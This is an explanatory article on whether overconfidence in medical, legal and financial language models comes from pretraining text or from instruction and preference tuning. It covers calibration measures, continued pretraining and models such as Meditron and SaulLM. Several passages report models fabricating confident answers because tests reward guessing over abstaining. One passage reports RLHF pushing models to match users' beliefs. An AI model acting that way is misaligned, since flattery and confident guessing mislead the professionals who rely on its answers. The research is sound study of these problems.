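# What medical, legal and financial language models show about where overconfidence comes from

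## Two explanations for overconfident professional answers and how domain-trained models test them

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most are general models that will answer questions about cooking, tax law or heart disease. Some developers have instead trained models on large amounts of text from one profession, such as Meditron for medicine, SaulLM for law and BloombergGPT for finance. Professional users need correct answers from such a model, but they also need some sign of when an answer is likely to be wrong, which language models are often bad at giving. The models tend to be overconfident, meaning that their answers express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

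In a well-known example from law, OpenAI's ChatGPT invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 US Supreme Court decision that recognised a right to same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had voted with the majority. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) mentions the episode and measures how common such inventions were by asking four models direct, checkable questions about randomly chosen federal cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The models' own certainty was a poor indicator of which answers were false.

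One explanation for this overconfidence is the text a model learns from. A competing explanation is the later training that turns the model into a helpful assistant. Medical, legal and financial models can help test these explanations because they differ from other models mainly in their training text.

### The stages of training

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. They begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model only continues text, so if the prompt is a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

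The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model on example requests paired with suitable answers until it responds to questions dependably. In preference tuning, people compare answers, or a second model scores them in people's place, and further training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Much of the literature calls instruction tuning and preference tuning together "post-training".

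The most direct way to make a medical or legal model is continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on next-word prediction, using raw text from the field such as journal articles or court opinions. Developers can also train the model on example questions and answers from the field. A model that has had either kind of extra training is called domain-adapted.

### The two explanations

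The pretraining explanation holds that overconfidence comes from the text the model learned to predict. It has two versions, which lead to opposite predictions. On the scarcity version, general text contains too little about rare diseases or minor court cases, so the model produces something plausible in place of the missing fact. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, reports as well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in the pretraining text, and points to healthcare and law as fields full of rare terms. On the register version, overconfidence comes from the tone of the text. Textbooks, judgments and analysts' reports often state their conclusions flatly, and a model that imitates them may do the same.

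According to the tuning explanation, overconfidence comes from instruction and preference tuning, and from tests that reward guessing. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how the scoring model that stands in for them inherits this preference. A plausible fabrication can then earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that RLHF can also push a model to match its confidence to the user's beliefs, whether or not the user is right.

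The other explanation is that tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that confident errors persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, and guessing scores better at any chance above zero. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers select models and methods by these scores, so methods that produce guessing tend to survive. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t; at t = 0.9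 the penalty is 9 points. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish how much of any given model's overconfidence the scores have caused.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to that paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but it also answers slightly fewer questions correctly.

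Both papers also show that a base model will make errors even if its pretraining text contains none. In a simplified setting, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect false birthdays at least 20% of the time. This doesn't support the pretraining explanation, because a model can make errors without being overconfident. Suppose a base model has no information about somebody's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Any date it prints will look definite and will almost certainly be wrong, but the model gives that date a probability of 1 in 365, which is exactly right.

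### Why next-word training rewards honest probabilities

That last point is the start of the main argument against the pretraining explanation. Pretraining minimises log loss (cross-entropy): each time the model predicts a token, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a type of sentence that continues in a certain way with frequency p, and let the model give that continuation probability q. The average penalty is

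L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected log loss, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only where the predicted probability q equals the true frequency p, so the average penalty is lowest there. With p = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.611 for predicting 0.7, 0.693 for predicting 0.5 and 0.765 for predicting 0.9. Exam grading has no such penalty. A right answer earns the same point whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.9.

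A loss with this property is a proper loss. A model trained on one can still give probabilities that don't match the true frequencies, because real models cannot represent every possible set of probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a simple case in which logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reaches the lowest log loss it can and its probabilities are still far from the true frequencies. The paper also proves that a model's probabilities are close to the true frequencies exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. If events to which a model gives 70% happen only 60% of the time, for example, relabelling every 70% as 60% would lower the loss. A large network is flexible enough to learn that relabelling, so it should already have done so after long training.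 The theorem does not cover this last step, which is a fairly weak assumption about real networks.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theory to free-text answers and test it. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned versions were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering, so tuning cannot be the only cause of poor calibration.

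This argument may not hold for exam questions, because the loss is an average over all the training text, and errors can cancel within an average. A model could be too sure about drug interactions and too unsure about song lyrics and still look well calibrated overall. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote. Their argument needs the no-easy-gains condition to hold on each test separately, and they assume it does, which they consider plausible when the test resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Trivia questions may meet that requirement, but it is harder to assume that medical licensing exam questions do.

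Training with log loss matches a model's next-word probabilities to how often text continues in each way, and the most common continuation may be false. Where many pages repeat a misconception, a model with well-calibrated next-word probabilities will favour it.

The theory concerns loss on fresh text, but developers minimise loss on the text they have. The two losses hardly differ when the collection is the size of the web, but they can differ when it is much smaller, as medical and legal collections are. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to memorisation of small datasets. If a developer makes many training passes over a medical or legal collection, the log-loss argument no longer guarantees that the model's probabilities will stay calibrated.

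### Three signs of confidence

So far "confidence" has mostly meant the probability a model assigns to an answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice question or one answer among many samples. Chatbot users rarely see these probabilities. They see whether the model abstains, by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining, and how it words its confidence, such as "certainly", "this may suggest" or "90% sure".

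The three signs can conflict. In the birthday example, the base model gives a date a tiny probability but states it without qualification. Abstention and wording also overlap, since "I would guess the fourth of May" is neither a refusal nor a plain assertion. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scoring of answers as correct, incorrect or abstained has no category for it.

### Measuring overconfidence

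A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual measure of departure from this is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups each covering a tenth of the scale, and takes a weighted average of the distance between confidence and accuracy:

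ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here N is the number of answers, n_m the number in group m, and accuracy_m and confidence_m the averages within that group. The bars around the difference remove its sign, so ECE does not show whether a model is too sure or too unsure. For that one needs the overconfidence gap:

Overconfidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right, and it gives 40 answers at 0.5 confidence and gets 20 right. Accuracy in the first group is 45/60 = 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence. Accuracy in the second group is 0.5, which matches its confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and overall accuracy is 0.65, so confidence minus accuracy is +0.09.

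If the 0.9 were 0.6 and everything else stayed the same, the distance in that group would still be 0.15 and the ECE would still be 0.09. But mean confidence would fall to 0.56, and the gap would become −0.09. A hospital would want to treat these two models very differently, even though their ECE is the same.

The gap can also hide errors that cancel out. A model that is overconfident on half its answers and underconfident by the same amount on the other half has a gap of zero but an ECE well above zero, so a careful comparison includes both figures.

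The clearest evidence for the tuning explanation comes from measurements of expected calibration error (ECE). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 disciplines. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in assistants' usual chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The effect varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.080 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smaller Gemma 3. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama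 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing.

Most of these comparisons treat tuning as one step. *BaseCal* (2026) plots the calibration of one model, Olmo 2, after each stage of tuning. It reports, citing earlier work, that overconfidence arises in both instruction tuning and RLHF.

The MMLU result is also limited as evidence of overconfidence, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed ECE over all four options of each question. If the four probabilities sum to one, they average 0.25, and exactly one option in four is correct, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy is zero for every model. The evidence of excess confidence comes from another experiment, in which models judged the same answer twice, once as their own and once as the user's. Asked whether the answer was correct, the models gave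 "true" a probability about 16 points higher when the answer was their own.

The pretraining explanation is more plausible for the confidence that models state in writing. The same researchers asked the models to state a percentage for each option. Tuning made these percentages less accurate in all six pairs, but the base models' percentages were already poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52, even though the probabilities they assigned to the options directly had an ECE of only 0.04 to 0.10.

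### What each explanation predicts

Testing the two explanations with domain text requires a pair of models that differ only in that one received extra training on text from the field. Both must then get the same instruction and preference tuning. The two explanations lead to different predictions for such a pair.

| Sign of confidence | Pretraining explanation | Tuning explanation |
|---|---|---|
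| Answer probabilities | The overconfidence gap on questions from the field shifts. An equal gap in both models counts against it. | The gap is similar in both models and grows in both after tuning. A large difference between them counts against it. |
| Abstention | The two models abstain at different rates. Equal rates count against it. | The rates match on questions that neither model can answer. A clear difference there counts against it. |
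| Wording | Answers take on the tone of the added text. Unchanged tone counts against it. | Both models sound alike. A lasting change of tone after identical tuning counts against it. |

The pretraining column is currently too easy to satisfy, since a shift in either direction would count as support. The two versions of the explanation are stricter. If scarcity is the cause, more medical text should narrow the gap on medical questions, because the model would guess less often. If register is the cause, more flat professional prose should widen the gap, or at least make the wording more assured, while hedged text, such as many clinical notes, should have the opposite effect.

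Under the tuning explanation, a model's confidence can still change after training on domain text. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and confidence from 0.75 to 0.85, the gap between them stays at 0.15, as the tuning explanation predicts. The gap can also narrow without any change in confidence. If tuning has pushed confidence to 0.90 on every question, the same rise in accuracy shrinks the gap from 0.30 to 0.20. A narrower gap is therefore evidence for the pretraining explanation only if confidence has changed, which a study cannot show if it reports only the gap.

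Abstention rates can mislead in a similar way, because a model that has read more cardiology should decline fewer cardiology questions, since it can answer more of them. Testing for overconfidence therefore requires questions with no answer, such as the dose of an invented drug or the holding of an invented case. *PhantomBench* follows this principle, and also found that models' behaviour on invented concepts closely tracks their behaviour on rare ones.

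Comparing models can test these explanations only if the models differ in domain training alone, and existing models seldom meet that condition. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. UltraMedical was less accurate at choosing the definition of a medical term (74.1% against 76.1%) and at telling technical from ordinary usage (53.1% against 58.8%). It was also more overconfident on both tasks. On the second task, UltraMedical made 368 errors on items that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it labelled an ordinary usage, such as "tablet" in a medication order, as jargon. These errors would support the register explanation if training on medical text had made the model more likely to read ordinary usage as technical. But UltraMedical's fine-tuning differed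 in both its data and its procedure, and Keng and Sun say that this prevents them from isolating the effect of domain training. They tried to train a controlled version themselves, but the resulting models were not reliable enough to use.

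## How medical, legal and financial text is added to a language model

Most domain-adapted models, like UltraMedical, differ from general models in more than their training text. Developers can include professional text in the original pretraining, which means building a new model from scratch. Continued pretraining of an existing model on this text costs far less, and many medical and legal models are made this way.

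### Choosing and cleaning the text

The first step is to collect a corpus, a body of text from the field. PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, is an obvious source of medical text. Legal text comes from many places and varies by country. Financial text can be hard to get. For *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) collected 16.7 billion tokens of US court opinions and 5.4 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts, but only 1.2 billion tokens of stock news, because they had limited access to news from before May 2022.

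The text then needs cleaning. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) took much of the text for their legal model, SaulLM-7B, from PDF files, which left page numbers in the middle of sentences and lines broken in odd places. They repaired what they could with rules. They then trained a small statistical model on legal text they had inspected, and used it to discard every paragraph with a high perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among nine tokens. Garbled or foreign-language text scores high. After this filter and the removal of near-duplicates, 30 billion of the 94 billion tokens remained.

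Removing duplicates matters for confidence as well as for quality. A court judgment that appears in five source collections counts five times in the loss, which has much the same effect as training on it five times. The argument that log loss produces calibrated probabilities is weakest when a model trains repeatedly on the same text.

Developers can also use perplexity to select text from a general collection. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained a small model on Wikipedia pages about medical terms, used it to score a large web collection, and kept the 50 billion tokens with the lowest perplexity. Their "medical" corpus is therefore web text that resembles Wikipedia's medical pages. Such a filter probably selects for tone as well as topic, so the text used to train the small model could affect how confident the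 added text sounds.

Clinical notes are largely missing from these collections. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) list the training text of ten medical language models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Where the developers disclosed it, the text is mainly PubMed articles, guidelines, exam questions and general chat data. They point out that clinical notes differ from research articles in form, content and surface language. So these models can't be used to test the register version's prediction about hedged clinical notes.

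### The objective, the number of tokens and the number of passes

Continued pretraining uses the same log loss as the original pretraining, averaged over all the tokens of the new text. At each step the model processes a batch of passages, and the training program changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that lowers this loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change. There are no questions or labels, and nobody rates the output. Learning facts helps lower the loss, but so does learning stock phrases, vocabulary and citation style, so a model can get much better at predicting legal prose without getting better at law.

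The amount of continued pretraining varies widely between models. The larger version of the medical model Meditron, described in *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023), trained for 23,000 steps, each on 512 passages of up to 4,096 tokens. That comes to about 48 billion tokens, or roughly one pass through the corpus, and would have taken 128 graphics processors about two weeks at the reported speed.

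Cheng and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The 32 is probably the total batch size, since the run took one day on 32 older processors. If so, each run covered at most 0.66 billion tokens, about 4% of their legal corpus. Their learning rate was a thirtieth of the one used for the smaller Meditron model. If a model's confidence didn't change after such light training, that would be weak evidence against the pretraining explanation.

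Hernández Cano and colleagues also report that Meditron's loss on held-out medical text fell along with its loss on the training text. Memorisation would have made the two losses diverge, so this suggests that the log-loss argument still holds after a single pass over the training text.

The added text may not be new to the model. Developers seldom disclose what they trained general models on, and Jeong and colleagues note that a general model may already have trained on the medical text that a developer later adds. In that case, continued pretraining changes the proportion of medical text more than its content, and the scarcity version of the pretraining explanation would predict a smaller effect.

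### What the model forgets

A network uses the same weights for everything it does. An update that improves its prediction of cardiology papers also changes weights it uses for arithmetic, conversation or answering questions, and the training loss on those papers doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at these other tasks. Losing earlier skills this way is called catastrophic forgetting.

In the best-known study of this problem in professional fields, Cheng and colleagues continued the pretraining of LLaMA-7B, a general base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, separately on raw biomedical, financial and legal text. They tested each resulting model in three ways. In prompting, the model answered questions directly, sometimes after a few worked examples. In fine-tuning, it first trained briefly on examples of the task. In knowledge probing, the researchers turned test items into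 plain text and checked which continuation the model gave the highest probability, which requires no skill at answering questions. The table gives average scores before and after training on the raw text.

| Test | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 44.2 → 41.7 | 58.6 → 57.6 | 34.2 → 35.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2 → 66.5 | 79.9 → 80.9 | 42.0 → 45.4 |
| Knowledge probing | 36.5 → 36.9 | not tested | 45.0 → 45.6 |

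Prompting scores fell by 2.5 points in biomedicine and 1 point in finance, and rose slightly in law. The paper's abstract calls the damage to question answering drastic, which overstates these results. Other models in the paper did somewhat worse. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA lost 3.9 points in biomedicine, and another general model, GPT-J, lost about a point in law. The gains in knowledge probing are too small to be strong evidence that the raw text taught the model something. The fine-tuning results are better evidence, since the domain-trained model scored higher in all three fields after training on the task.

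Cheng and colleagues suggest that text from a single field contains too few patterns resembling questions and answers, so a model trained on it gets worse at answering questions. This could distort measurements of its confidence. A model that has become worse at the multiple-choice format may spread its probability more evenly over the letters A to D, and so look less confident, even if its representation of medicine hasn't changed.

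Guo and colleagues measured when continued pretraining lowers a model's scores. They trained OpenLlama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on 50 billion more tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion. Its average medical score dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and eventually passed its starting point. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text about medical terms fell steadily, so the model was getting better at predicting medical text even while its scores on medical questions were dropping. They saw the same V-shaped curve in law and on tests of common sense.

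They call the dip a stability gap, a term from research on image models. The idea is to split the gradient G, the direction in which training moves the weights, into two parts:

G = α × G_plasticity + (1 − α) × G_stability

The plasticity part lowers the loss on the new text, and the stability part preserves what the model could already do. Early in training the plasticity part is larger, so old skills decay. This raises the loss on the general language in medical text, which strengthens the stability part until the skills return. The evidence for this account is indirect. It consists of the dip in common sense and a finding that weights in the lower layers of the network at first moved more than those in the upper layers. OpenLlama also had little medical skill to lose. Before medical training it scored between 25% and 26% on three of the four medical tests, all with four options, where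 guessing gives 25%.

Meditron shows a milder version of the pattern in a far more capable model. After 10 billion tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model scored about a point lower on four of its five medical tests, but by the end of training it scored above its starting point on all five. If the smaller estimate of how much Cheng and colleagues trained their models is right, their runs ended within the range where Guo and colleagues found the dip. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues attribute to raw text may then be a temporary dip that longer training would have reversed, although the two groups used different models and learning rates.

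### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some general text into the professional corpus to help the model retain its earlier skills. Before the main run, Hernández Cano and colleagues trained trial versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on PubMed papers with and without 400 million tokens of general text, about 1% of the mixture. After identical fine-tuning, the version with replay averaged 56.2% on four medical tests, compared with 54.6% for the version without it.

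Guo and colleagues needed more replay. Their model averaged 37.4% with no general tokens added to the medical text and 37.5% with 5 billion. The average rose to 39.5% with 10 billion, then fell to 38.7% with 15 billion. The right amount probably depends on the model and the corpus.

Their own method did better, reaching 40.7% with 20 billion training tokens instead of 50 billion. It keeps only the text that looks most medical, mixes it with general sources in the proportions used in the original pretraining, and trains on the smaller set several times. The accuracy gain is clear, at least in a small model, but the repeated training is a risk for calibration, since memorisation can make a model overconfident without lowering its accuracy.

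Another remedy changes the text itself. Cheng and colleagues turned each raw document into a reading-comprehension exercise by adding a few tasks after it, which they generated with simple search patterns. A document's title became the answer to a request for a summary. Where "therefore" or "however" joined two sentences, the exercise asked whether the first entailed the second. The answer was "yes" for "therefore" and "no" for "however". The researchers mixed these exercises with general instruction data and called the resulting model AdaptLLM.

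AdaptLLM recovered the lost ground and passed the original LLaMA-7B in all three fields. The paper also reports what each ingredient achieved alone:

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Reading-comprehension text | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
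| Reading-comprehension text and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

General instructions with no professional text beat the reading-comprehension text in finance and law. Much of AdaptLLM's improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary instruction data, so it would be hard to attribute a change in its confidence to the professional text. The exercises may also affect confidence directly. Each one comes with an answer, so none gives the model practice in declining to answer. Exercises where the answer is "yes" because an author wrote "therefore" also train the model to accept the author's conclusion.

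*Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces AdaptLLM's search patterns with a language model that writes the questions and answers, and groups related documents to give each exercise more context. It reports a gain of more than 5% over AdaptLLM. *TransformLLM* (2024) applies a similar method to legal text. With both methods, the trained model picks up habits from the model that writes the exercises, possibly including how it expresses confidence.

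It is also possible to repair a model after training by averaging its weights with those of the original:

mixed weight = (1 − a) × original weight + a × adapted weight

If a weight was 0.20 in the original model and 0.30 after medical training, a = 0.5 gives 0.25. The developer applies the same formula to every weight and chooses a by testing several values. Mixing the weights makes sense only because the adapted model started as a copy of the original, so a given weight still does roughly the same job in both. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network.

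Averaging two models' weights takes almost no compute, since it needs no further training, but it makes the cause of the merged model's confidence harder to identify. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the merged model's probabilities are not the average of the two models' probabilities, and developers have to measure its calibration separately. They can also average a base model adapted to medical text with an instruction-tuned version of the original. The result combines some of the effects of both kinds of training.

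### Meditron

Meditron comes in two sizes, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, each built from the Llama 2 base model of the same size. Hernández Cano and colleagues trained on 46.7 billion tokens and held back another 1.4 billion to monitor the loss. About 87% of the training text was full research papers from PubMed and PubMed Central, 12% was abstracts of papers whose full text they could not obtain, and a little under 1% was general text for replay.

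The remainder, 107 million tokens or about 0.2%, was a new collection of clinical guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Guidelines tell clinicians what to do, and they are the part of the corpus closest to the flat, authoritative prose that makes models overconfident under the register version of the pretraining explanation. They are unlikely to have set Meditron's tone because they make up so little of the corpus. Research papers are less consistently authoritative, since their authors often hedge their conclusions.

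The team chose this mixture because it scored best on medical exam questions in trial runs. If such tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, some of any effect attributed to medical text alone may come from using these tests to choose the mixture.

Meditron had no general instruction tuning or preference tuning. Its developers fine-tuned copies of it for three passes on the training questions of individual medical tests, and did the same to Llama 2 for comparison. These copies answer exam questions but are not assistants. The developers advise against medical use without much more alignment and testing.

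### SaulLM

SaulLM-7B is Mistral AI's general base model, Mistral 7B, trained further on 30 billion tokens of cleaned legal text from the United States, Europe and Australia. The text includes court opinions, company filings, legislation, court transcripts and patent documents. Some of the most frequent ten-word sequences are stock phrases from patent rejections, such as "rejected under 35 U.S.C. 103 as being unpatentable over". The corpus contains a lot of this conclusory prose, which makes SaulLM a better test of the register explanation than Meditron.

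Because Mistral AI had not disclosed its training data, Colombo and colleagues could not train on the original text again. As substitutes, they used text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the code site GitHub, which made up about 2% of the mixture. They also added two large collections of instruction data to the pretraining data, and they suspect that these instructions account for much of the base model's strength. SaulLM-7B therefore differs from Mistral 7B by more than the added legal text, even before the stage that the developers call instruction tuning.

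The developers tuned SaulLM-7B-Instruct on 600,000 general instructions, covering mathematics, code and conversation, and on artificial legal dialogues. To make the dialogues, they had an instruction-tuned Mistral model turn legal documents into conversations in which a simulated user asks increasingly specific questions and a simulated assistant explains its reasoning. These dialogues may have passed on some of Mistral's manner of answering. Early experiments with preference tuning brought no meaningful improvement, so the developers left it out.

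Later in 2024 the developers released two larger models, SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B, named for their billions of parameters. The developers started from Mistral AI's Mixtral models, in which only part of the network runs for each token, and trained them on about 540 billion tokens of legal text, eighteen times as much as the smaller SaulLM model had. They then added legal instruction tuning and preference tuning, which the smaller model had not received, both partly on synthetic data. Comparing a large SaulLM model with the smaller one would therefore mix the effect of preference tuning with the effects of size and additional legal text.

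### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT from scratch in 2023 rather than continuing the pretraining of an existing model. BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters. Its training data contained about 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news, company filings and press releases, and about 345 billion tokens of general text. The published model is a base model, without instruction or preference tuning.

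Training from scratch largely avoids the problem of forgetting, because the model is trained on general and financial text together throughout. But it has a serious drawback for studying where overconfidence comes from, because BloombergGPT has no matching model trained without the financial text. Cheng and colleagues compare it with LLaMA-7B, which differs in size, developer, general training text and much else. It is also debatable what a matching model should be trained on. A model trained on only the 345 billion general tokens would have had half as much text overall, while one that replaced the financial text with more general text would have had twice as much general text.

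### The nearest general counterparts

Jeong and colleagues pair each of their medical models with the general model it was built from and describe the two as differing only in medical adaptation. But that adaptation often consists of training on exam questions, flashcards or chat data, which is closer to instruction tuning than to continued pretraining. The order of the stages can also differ. BioMistral, for example, is an instruction-tuned Mistral model that was then trained on PubMed papers, so the raw text may have undone part of the tuning.

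Meditron and Llama 2 are a strictly matched pair, apart from the small share of replay text, and so are LLaMA-7B and the versions that Cheng and colleagues trained on raw text. The copies of Llama 2 and Meditron fine-tuned on the same exam questions are also matched. All of these are either base models or models fine-tuned on exam questions. A fair comparison of abstention and tone would require a matched pair of full assistants, and none of the models described here belongs to one.

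| Domain model | Nearest general counterpart | Training stages on which they differ | Matched pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B and 70B | Llama 2 base model of the same size | Continued pretraining on medical text with about 1% general text | Yes |
| Meditron fine-tuned on exam questions | Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same questions | Continued pretraining only, as above | Yes |
| LLaMA-7B trained on raw biomedical, financial or legal text | LLaMA-7B | Continued pretraining on the raw text of one field | Yes |
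| AdaptLLM | LLaMA-7B | Continued pretraining on rewritten domain text; general instruction data | No |
| SaulLM-7B | Mistral 7B | Continued pretraining on legal text with about 2% general text; instruction data within the pretraining | No |
| SaulLM-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | All the differences in the previous row; different instruction tuning, part of it legal | No |
| SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B | Instruction-tuned Mixtral models | Continued pretraining on legal text; legal instruction tuning; legal preference tuning | No |
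| BloombergGPT | None; only unrelated general models | Every stage, beginning with the original pretraining | No |

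## Whether more medical text makes answers more accurate

If medical models are overconfident because they saw too little medical text in pretraining, then reading more of it should make their answers more accurate, and so their confidence should fit those answers better. Developers usually report that medical text raises accuracy, but their comparisons often put the general model at a disadvantage. Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten medical models, testing each against the general model it was built from.

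### Ten medical models against their starting models

The tests cover 22 text datasets by the paper's count, although its tables list 21. Thirteen test medical knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice exam questions. The other eight contain questions about clinical notes, such as whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for. Every question has one correct answer from a fixed list.

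A question layout that helps one language model may lower another's accuracy, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined eleven layouts, ten random and one default, with ten sets of three worked examples, which gave 110 candidate prompts. Each model answered up to 500 practice questions with every candidate, and the researchers used its best-scoring prompt in the test.

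To separate real differences from luck, the researchers used the bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new samples from the test questions, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and computed the difference in accuracy between the two models on each sample. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of these differences were all above zero, a loss if they were all below zero, and a tie otherwise. They did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so chance probably accounts for some of the wins and losses.

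Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.0% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 34.8%. With three examples, they won 12.4% and lost 38.2%. On clinical notes with three examples, they won 26.7%, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covered seven models and no clinical notes, and its figures on medical knowledge were almost the same.

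That last result comes from only three of the eight clinical datasets, because the notes in the other five were too long to leave room for examples. The percentages describe 30 comparisons, with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses. Two of the three datasets contain only questions about abbreviations.

The ten models also differ in the training data their developers added, and only raw text is directly relevant to the pretraining explanation. Four models had only raw text, mainly PubMed articles: the two Meditron models, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM. Four had question-and-answer or chat data. Three of these are versions of Med42, trained mostly on exam questions, flashcards and general instructions, though the first version's main sources also include a collection of COVID-19 research papers. The fourth, Clinical Camel, was trained on shared chatbot conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles and 4,000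 exam questions. The developers of the two OpenBioLLM models have not disclosed their data.

The table converts the paper's percentages into counts of wins, ties and losses and splits them by training data. The knowledge rows leave out Med42, whose developers had trained it on those question sets.

| Questions and setting | All models | Raw text only | Question-and-answer or chat data | Undisclosed |
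|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no examples | 8–50–31 | 4–28–20 | 3–7–1 | 1–15–10 |
| Knowledge, three examples | 11–44–34 | 6–20–26 | 0–7–4 | 5–17–4 |
| Knowledge, after fine-tuning | 14–12–0 | 11–5–0 | 0–2–0 | 3–5–0 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 21–27–27 | 2–6–19 | 17–12–3 | 2–9–5 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 8–5–17 | 3–2–7 | 4–3–5 | 1–0–5 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 5–68–2 | 0–26–1 | 4–27–1 | 1–15–0 |

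The largest difference is on clinical notes without examples in the prompt, where the raw-text models won 2 of 27 comparisons and the models trained with question-and-answer or chat data won 17 of 32. Some of this difference has little to do with medicine. Clinical Camel and the first Med42 account for 13 of the 17 wins, and both started from the Llama 2 base model, which may not answer in a usable form without an example to copy. With three examples, the difference almost disappears.

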